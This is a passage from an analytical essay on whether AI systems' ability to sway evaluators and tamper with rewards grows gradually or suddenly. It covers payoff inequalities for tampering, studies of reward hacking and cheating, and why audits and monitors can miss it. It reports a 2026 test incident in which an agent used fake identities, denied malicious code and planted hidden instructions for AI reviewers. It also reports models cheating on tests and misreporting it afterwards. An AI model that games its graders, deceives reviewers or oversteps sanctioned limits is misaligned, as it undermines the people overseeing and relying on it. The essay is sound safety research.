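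Model judges are best for comparing set-ups, such as one with a single advocate and one with two, where differences are large and researchers can later check them with people. They are a poor basis for predicting how many wrong answers a human reviewer would approve. However, many developers use models as judges in training and testing, and measurements of a model's persuadability apply directly there because the model is the actual evaluator.

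## How a gradual ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour

Researchers can often make a jump disappear by scoring outputs more finely, but a pass/fail score is the right measure when a real decision depends on a cutoff. For example, a program that a reviewer almost approves still doesn't ship. In such cases, a jump in the pass rate matters even if the ability behind it grew steadily.

### Reviewers with a pass mark

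Take an invented example. Reviewers rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that an answer is right, and they approve it if the rating is above 50. A small model's wrong answers get an average rating of 40. Each tenfold increase in compute makes the model more persuasive and adds 1.6 points, about the same slope as in the political conversations. After n tenfold steps, wrong answers average 40 + 1.6n. If the ratings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approve is

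Φ((1.6n − 10)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average.

| Tenfold steps | Average rating | Approved if σ = 1 | Approved if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8 | almost 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 46.4 | 0.02% | 24% |
| 5 | 48.0 | 2% | 34% |
| 6 | 49.6 | 34% | 47% |
| 7 | 51.2 | 88% | 59% |
| 8 | 52.8 | 99.7% | 71% |

The average rating rises by the same amount in every row, so the difference between the last two columns comes entirely from the spread of the ratings. When reviewers nearly agree, a developer who stopped testing after four steps would see about one approval per 6,300 wrong answers. Three steps later, reviewers would approve most wrong answers. When reviewers disagree more, they approve 2% of wrong answers even from the smallest model, and the rate rises gradually.

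A developer can also make the change more sudden by combining reviewers' verdicts. Suppose the wider spread comes entirely from differences between reviewers, and nine reviewers judge each answer independently, with the majority deciding whether to approve it. The approval rates after five, six and seven steps are then 16%, 42% and 72%, compared with 34%, 47% and 59% for a single reviewer.

The real slope for reviewers could be quite different, because Wen and colleagues' reviewers judged models of only one size and the 1.6 figure comes from people whose task had no right answer.

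### When tampering pays

In this example, the model always makes its wrong answers as persuasive as it can. An agent that plans might instead hold back until tampering is worth the risk. Suppose that tampering gains the agent G if it works and costs it C if someone catches it, and that it works with probability q. On average, an attempt gains

qG − (1 − q)C

which is above zero only when

q > C/(G + C)

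If C equals G, tampering is worthwhile if it works more than half the time. If C is nine times G, it is worthwhile only if it works more than 90% of the time. In the second case, an agent whose chance of success rose gradually from 10% to 89% would never try, so observers would see no change in its behaviour, but at 91% it would try every time.

This produces a jump in behaviour even when the evaluators' verdicts change gradually. With σ = 5, a wrong answer's chance of approval would reach 88% after ten tenfold steps and 94% after eleven. An agent with C nine times G would go from never tampering to always tampering between those two steps. A heavier penalty delays the first attempt but also makes it more likely to succeed.

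G and C depend partly on how well the agent could do honestly. Count an approved answer as 1 and a rejected one as 0, let h be the chance that the evaluator approves the agent's honest work, and let K be an extra penalty for getting caught. Tampering beats honest work when

q > (h + K)/(1 + K)

With no extra penalty, this condition becomes q > h. If evaluators approve 95% of the agent's honest work on an easy task, the agent would tamper only if tampering worked more than 95% of the time. On a task it almost never solves, a 10% chance that tampering works could be enough. The agent should therefore start tampering on hard tasks before easy ones. If a test mixes tasks of many difficulties, the overall rate of tampering could rise gradually even though the agent switches suddenly on each task.

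### Misjudged odds and early attempts

All of this assumes an agent that compares its options in advance and accurately estimates its odds of success. Language models tend to misjudge these odds. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it, and every model overestimated its chances.

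In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine contracts in turn, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated odds of success, but those odds were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and accepted only about half the time by the fifth contract, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. *Blind Spots* (2026) found overconfidence in newer models too. On one set of tasks, their predicted success rates exceeded their actual rates by 13 to 38 percentage points.

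If a model overestimated its chance of tampering successfully by 20 points, and C were nine times G, it would start tampering when its true chance of success was about 70%, so around three in ten of its first attempts would fail. Neither study tested tampering, though. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, more capable Claude models were less overconfident. If the same were true of tampering, early failures would become rarer as models improved.

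Models in training may also tamper without weighing the odds, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. They let the models rewrite the function that tested their programs, but didn't prompt them to. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, so the reward itself had a threshold.

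The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step of training. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still included checks that the model's program couldn't pass. From about step 10, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, but they replaced the checks with statements that just printed a message, and successful tampering soon dominated. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both models with all five random seeds.

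Successful tampering in this experiment was rare at first and then increased steeply, much as the inequality predicts, but attempts were already common at the start. The final increase also depended on how often honest work succeeded. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to tampering. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, lower limits made both models return to tampering sooner.

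Failure can have a similar effect within a single task. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal in three models that rises as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, it rose over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing the signal moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but reducing it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. This fits the inequality fairly well, since repeated failure is evidence that honest work won't succeed, but a learned habit of cheating when things go badly would produce the same pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal didn't distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that ended in honest failure, so something else must matter in that model.

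How long an agent would wait depends on its goals. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a model that seeks reward only for its current task can't wait for a better opportunity, and often has little reason to avoid being caught later. Its C is therefore low, and it would start tampering while its attempts still often failed. A model with long-term goals would have more to lose and could wait.

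### Would a capable agent take control of its reward?

The inequality gives the point at which tampering becomes worthwhile but doesn't show that a capable agent would look for ways to tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that it would in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They start with a thought experiment, which Cohen also explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

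The agent has to learn from experience where reward comes from, and two explanations fit everything it has observed. Reward could be the number on the box, or it could be the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, improving the world raises reward under either explanation. But the agent could find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it no longer needs to improve anything to get that reward.

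A test that will probably fail can still be worth running if it sacrifices little reward. As an invented example, suppose the box reads 0.7, the agent assigns a 1% probability to the camera explanation, and running the test means losing one step's reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent gains an extra 0.3 on every later step, so the expected gain is 0.003 per step. The total expected gain exceeds the 0.7 lost if the agent is planning for more than about 233 further steps. An agent that succeeded would also have a reason to stop people from taking the card away, which is why Cohen and colleagues consider this dangerous.

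The argument has six premises. It assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do, and that it plans rationally, including about what is worth finding out. It also assumes that the agent has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and that a test takes little effort. The last two premises are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably take control of the reward if nobody can prove that this is impossible, and that a much more capable agent can probably beat the people trying to stop it.

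Several of these could fail in practice. An agent that had only ever seen chessboards might never consider the camera explanation, and one that planned only a few steps ahead wouldn't gain back the reward it lost by running the test. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted planning, imitating people and avoiding risk as possible safeguards, but have concerns about each.

The argument is about how capable agents would eventually behave, so it can't show how capable an agent has to be before it behaves that way. It does suggest the change could be sudden. An agent that couldn't think of the test would behave as its designers intended, while a slightly more capable one could run the test and then abandon the intended task.

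Everitt and colleagues also expect tampering to become more common as agents improve, but they show that some designs remove the incentive. In their example, an agent gains a point for every diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for every rock. If it could edit its reward function so that each rock earned a point, it could push in three rocks and score 3. An agent that judged every plan by its current reward function would score that plan −3, so it would gain nothing from the edit. This protection doesn't depend on the agent being too weak to make the edit, so it should hold however capable the agent becomes. Corrupting the information that reaches the reward function, as with the card in front of the camera, is a separate problem and needs other safeguards. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a language model will follow either kind of design.

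Another common safeguard is to penalise a model for straying too far from its original behaviour while it trains on rewards. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove that this can fail for an advanced agent if the original model predicts what a trusted agent would do. They say current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, though an experiment with a language model suggested the result could matter in practice.

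A more basic objection is that training may not produce agents that aim at reward. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns common training methods in which reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Under these methods, an agent rewarded for eating pizza might come to value pizza and be indifferent to the reward signal. The essay would call the agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably preferred getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The objection is weaker when an agent has to learn a task as it goes. An agent playing an unfamiliar video game has to find out what raises its score and then do more of it, which is hard to distinguish from pursuing reward.

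Evidence from language models partly supports each side. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of trials. But Højmark and colleagues found that o3's behaviour depended more and more on the grader as training continued. When they asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, it answered 4 because a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

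They chose that example because it was striking, but it wasn't an isolated case. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that two checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts in tests designed to reveal such behaviour. Pleasing a grader is much less drastic than rewriting one. But language models learn about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen reward-seeking more easily than it could in an agent that started without those concepts.

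### Sudden shifts under a wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for sudden shifts in simpler agents. In four simulations, agents controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a proxy reward, which only approximated the real goal, and measured the true reward separately. Depending on the simulation, the largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

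| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
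| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest shift happened when agents controlled cars joining a highway. The real goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge and left them there. The cars already on the highway far outnumbered these, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because some cars never got through.

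Commute time is a continuous metric, so a pass mark can't explain the sudden drop in true reward. The reward dropped because the larger networks followed a different plan, as the agent in the tampering example does once q is high enough. Pan and colleagues' agents found their plan by trial and error, without calculating risk.

In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging, which the proxy did not measure. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but made treatment more expensive, without a sudden shift. In Riverraid, the result again depended on whether network size or training time increased. Larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it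 when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement.

Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even in cases where the true reward fell, so a proxy can look sound when a developer checks it against ordinary behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that compare a new agent with a smaller, trusted one, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, but on every task at least one detector scored above 70%.

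Four shifts in nine set-ups show that sudden changes can happen, but they don't show how common such changes are, because the researchers made the proxies wrong on purpose. They identified the shifts from graphs and from the agents' behaviour, and didn't test whether a gradual curve would fit equally well. None of the agents was a language model or had an evaluator to persuade. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends isn't enough by itself to keep AI systems safe, and their results support that.

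### Later tests on language models

Tests on language models haven't shown a simple rise in cheating with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents public tests to work with and then scored their programs on hidden ones. Strong and weak models both did well on the public tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their public and hidden test scores, though no model's gap was zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time in how often models cheated on programming problems, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. Both studies compare finished models that differ in much more than size, so neither directly repeats Pan and colleagues' experiment.

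Comparing q and h suggests why cheating might fall. A more capable model is better at both cheating and honest work, so it may have less to gain by cheating on a fixed set of tasks. It could still cheat on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games they could cheat at, and for most models and games, cheating became steadily more common as the games got harder. A developer who kept using the same test could see cheating decline while it was becoming more common on the hardest tasks.

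The timing of cheating during training also partly fits this explanation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models started to cheat when their true performance levelled off, which is when honest work stopped increasing their reward. In two others, true performance fell as cheating began, and the cheating may have caused the fall.

More capable models may mainly start exploiting a reward sooner. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers planted a fake reward that models could earn by using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited it earlier in training than models that didn't, so a comparison partway through would have shown a large difference, but both ended up exploiting it almost as much as possible.

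Cheating can also increase suddenly without further training. When the models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* could remember earlier games, those that cheated once tended to cheat again. A single lucky attempt could therefore turn a model that rarely cheated into one that cheated often, although its underlying ability hadn't changed.

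## What each answer means for detecting tampering early

If influence over evaluators grows smoothly, developers should get some warning. The first models to tamper would be bad at it, so most of their attempts would fail and someone could notice them. Suppose reviewers approve 4% of one model's wrong answers, 6% for a model trained with ten times the compute and 8% for one trained with a hundred times. A developer who can tolerate 12% could extrapolate the trend, expect to reach that limit after about two more tenfold increases in compute, and look for better reviewers before then.

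If influence jumps, the same developer might record 0% three times and then 40%. The first three results would be accurate, but the developer couldn't tell from them how close the jump was. It would need precautions, such as a second check on every approved answer, in place before the first bad result, and would have to decide how cautious to be without a trend to go by. An agent that tampers only when it will probably succeed could produce the same pattern even if its influence had grown smoothly.

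The metric argument seems to favour gradual growth, which would be easier to detect early. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a university news article about the paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, ends with Schaeffer's view of artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". But we would see it coming only if someone measured a quantity that changes smoothly, and measured it often enough.

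When their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the invented reviewers with a pass mark of 50 approved about one wrong answer in 6,300 after four tenfold increases in compute. A developer who recorded only verdicts would need about 19,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval. After 300 verdicts with no approvals, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. But the average rating rose from 44.8 after the third increase to 46.4 after the fourth, and fewer than ten ratings of each model would usually be enough to detect that rise. With a standard deviation of 5, it would take about 150 ratings of each model.

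The timing of tests also affects how much warning a developer gets. A developer who tested these reviewers after the fourth and sixth steps would see approvals rise from 0.02% to 34%. One who started at the fifth step and tested after every fourfold increase in compute would see 2%, 15% and 47%. That rise is still fast, but it leaves a chance to react at 15%. If the underlying quantity jumps, as the probability of the right token did in the Pythia models, a finer metric would show the jump but give no advance warning.

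### How many people a test needs

Smooth growth can also be too slow to see between one model and the next. To compare the average ratings that two groups of people give after talking to two different models, a researcher needs about

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

people per model. Here δ is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings. The usual 5% significance level sets z₁ at 1.96, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

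*Levers* found that a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 pp to a model's effect on political opinions. If σ is 20, detecting that difference takes 2 × 400 × 7.85 / 2.53, or about 2,500 people per model. The fitted line predicts a difference a tenth as large from 26% more compute. Because δ is squared, detecting it would take a hundred times as many people, about 250,000 per model. Even if one model had twice the compute of the other, comparing them would take about 55,000 people in total.

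Researchers can use fewer people if they ask for opinions before the conversation as well as after it. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, they need only 36% as many people, or about 900 per model for the 1.59 pp difference. They can also fit a line through several models. With four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, about 250 people per model would be enough to detect the same slope, even without the earlier ratings. But this second reduction depends on the trend being linear, which a developer worried about a jump can't assume.

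For reviewers, the corresponding calculation uses the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they approve. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from 4% takes about 1,100 wrong answers per model, and distinguishing 30% from 32% takes about 8,400. These figures assume independent verdicts, so the researcher needs more wrong answers when a few reviewers each judge many, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

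### What to track

The most direct measure of influence is the false positive rate, or how often reviewers approve wrong answers, on questions whose answers the developer already knows. That rate could also rise because the reviewers have become more lenient or have less time. The developer can check by mixing in some answers from an old model. If the reviewers approve more of those than they used to, the reviewers have changed. If they don't, the new model is probably better at getting wrong work approved.

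Reviewers should record how confident they are as well as whether they approve. When the evaluator is a language model, the developer can often read its probability of approval directly. These confidence measures are most useful while the false positive rate is still near zero. Once that rate rises, it matters more because it measures how much wrong work is approved.

One training run may also be unrepresentative, because runs that differ only in their random seed don't always produce the same abilities. If one run in ten produced a model that could fool a particular evaluator, a developer who trained a single model would miss this 90% of the time, and one who trained ten would miss it 35% of the time. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model ten times, but small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly.

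Models should be tested after every change in post-training, however small it looks, because OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update that didn't make the model any larger. The tests need to measure something other than approval, since the change they are meant to detect would raise an approval score.

### Choosing a margin without a trend

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, originally required a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the models it had tested and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

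Anthropic (2026) also admits on its page of policy updates that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The company was therefore assuming smooth growth, which was reasonable for general capabilities in 2024 but is a much less secure assumption for influence over expert reviewers, which nobody had measured across model sizes.

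A buffer measured in compute also gives little protection against post-training. On the trend line from the *Levers* experiments, a sixfold compute buffer corresponds to about 1.2 percentage points of persuasive effect. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points, almost three times as much, apparently without making the model larger. It would be safer to define the buffer in terms of the quantity that matters, such as the false positive rate, and to measure that quantity again after each update. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy partly did this by requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements.

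Developers can also look for a jump before it affects their real evaluators. Fine-tuning a model on the task can show that an ability is close, and so can picking its most persuasive reply from many. Developers can also test the model on evaluators who are deliberately worse than those they rely on. In the invented example, if hurried reviewers rated wrong answers 3.2 points higher than careful reviewers did, their approval rate would reach any given level two tenfold steps earlier. This works only if the two groups fail for the same reason. OpenAI's o3 persuaded ordinary people in Moore and colleagues' game but failed against a strict program, so success with a weaker audience doesn't always mean that the model will soon persuade a stronger one.

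### When the evaluator is the measuring instrument

A model that gets better at influencing evaluators changes the verdicts that developers use to measure it, so they may not notice that its influence is growing. Arithmetic tests don't have this problem, because a model can't change the right answers by getting better at arithmetic.

Suppose reviewers approve a share p of wrong answers, and a second group audits everything they approve. The auditors are just as easy to fool, but their mistakes are independent of the reviewers'. The audit finds an error only when a wrong answer fooled the reviewers but not the auditors, which happens for a share p(1 − p) of wrong answers.

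| Wrong answers approved by reviewers | Wrong answers caught by the audit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |

As the model becomes more influential, the number of errors the audit finds rises, levels off and then falls. A developer who found errors in 9% of cases couldn't tell from the audit alone whether the reviewers had approved 10% or 90% of the wrong answers. The problem gets worse if the same answers tend to fool both reviewers and auditors. A new reward model trained on the audited verdicts will learn to approve the errors the audit missed.

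Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't reliably reveal cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK institute AISI, reports on hacking tests in which models had to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. Every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI found the attempts with a language-model monitor and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

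Developers need some evidence outside the model's influence. Known answers and thorough tests are the best source, because persuasion can't change whether an answer matches or a program passes. But these exist only for problems that someone can already solve or check, and evaluators are easiest to fool on other problems. Models also make fewer errors as they improve. A model that gets 99% of 10,000 questions right leaves only 100 errors to show to reviewers, too few to measure precisely how often they approve wrong answers.

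A researcher can get around the shortage by telling the model to defend wrong answers, but this measures what the model can do, not how often it would do it unasked. Google DeepMind (2026) addresses both questions by measuring how effective a model's manipulation is and how prone the model is to manipulate. It compares people who receive no AI influence with people who talk to a model under explicit or non-explicit steering. Models now often suspect they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that such a model may appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release.

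Delayed outcomes provide another check, such as whether an approved program later crashes or a forecast turns out to be right. The main drawback is the wait. Suppose half of all hidden bugs come to light within six months, at a steady rate, and a developer releases a new model every two months. When the next model is ready, only about a fifth of the bugs that the previous model got past reviewers will have appeared. A rising false positive rate would look low for several releases. Some bugs also never surface because nobody uses the program in a way that triggers them, and a capable agent may be able to tamper with the records of what it did.

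Independent judges are quicker. If two judges each approve 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 4%. If both make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Judges are more likely to make unrelated mistakes if they use different methods, don't see the model's argument for its answer and played no part in training the model. Even these precautions may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues' model wrote wrong programs that passed tests it had never seen. Using several language models as judges is cheap, but they may share training data and therefore weaknesses. The developer also has to make sure that the judges are independent, because an incident in 2026 showed that this can't be assumed.

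### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks. AISI ran the test 122 times, with open internet access and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

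In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The evaluator was one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the maintainers, then used several fake identities to pressure the evaluator to approve the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that one fake account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When another user said the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new malicious version and claimed to have corrected an accident. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review the change. The maintainer rejected the change.

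This attempt was elaborate, easy to recognise and unsuccessful, as smooth growth predicts for early attempts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

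The incident also shows the danger of relying on a clean record. AISI had allowed internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Earlier cases of tampering might not have helped much either, because those documented by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, targeted automated graders, not people, according to The Record.

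A clean result from a small number of runs can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. If those 44 runs were divided evenly, each of the five models had about nine. A model that takes unsanctioned actions in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of taking none in nine runs.

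None of this shows whether Mythos 5's ability to influence people grew gradually or suddenly. The attempt reveals a good deal about the model's disposition but little about its ability, because only one maintainer had to decide. Later tests also measured disposition. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the episode from a certain point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in AISI's own replays, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

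AISI's separate study of cheating found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods matter a great deal, so a difference that large between models may not be a sudden effect of capability. The set-up also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task without going out of bounds, which lowers the apparent value of honest work in the tampering inequality. In other runs, though, agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions affected real people.

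### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The largest developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The developers disagree about whether to include persuasion among these abilities. The current frameworks are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

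| Developer | Persuasion or manipulation | Closest provision on influencing evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An exploratory threshold, for misuse by people | A level for models that can get around basic oversight |
| OpenAI | A risk category with no defined levels | An exploratory level whose examples include hidden flaws that survive expert review |
| Anthropic | No threshold | A warning that AI systems could manipulate tests and safety evidence |

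Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably cause severe harm as a result. The company doesn't give a number for "substantially". It calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage, and it may change the threshold considerably. A model that persuaded its own reviewers to approve bad code would fit better under the separate level for stealth, which the company treats as a sign that the model might undermine human control.

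Of the three frameworks, Google DeepMind's does the most to prepare for growth between tests. It sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level to warn if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment, and it allows for more frequent tests if progress speeds up. The company also checks for changes in capability after post-training runs. However, those checks start with measures such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and an update could make a model much better at winning approval without changing either. The framework says only that the company may follow these checks with lighter versions of its more specific tests.

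The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks, including persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion, leaving three. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that persuasion had been one of the best things about the original and was missing from similar frameworks at other companies. He also quotes OpenAI's explanation, which pointed to its rules against using its products to manipulate political views. Those rules cover how customers use a product and don't stop a model from influencing the people who evaluate it.

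The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes "harmful manipulation" again. OpenAI defines this mainly as influence operations and election interference, and says that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for political campaigns, which need time and a large audience, but it is less suitable for evaluator influence, because a model that influences its evaluators can affect the verdicts that lead to its release. OpenAI's provisions on loss of control come closer to covering this risk, since one of their levels covers models that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods.

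Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion, but it deals most directly with contaminated evidence. It warns that AI systems used inside AI companies might be able to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. It recommends that, once AI can automate most AI research, safety analyses consider whether a model has manipulated much of the key evidence. A model might reach that research threshold long after it has learned to mislead a reviewer who has ten minutes to check a program.
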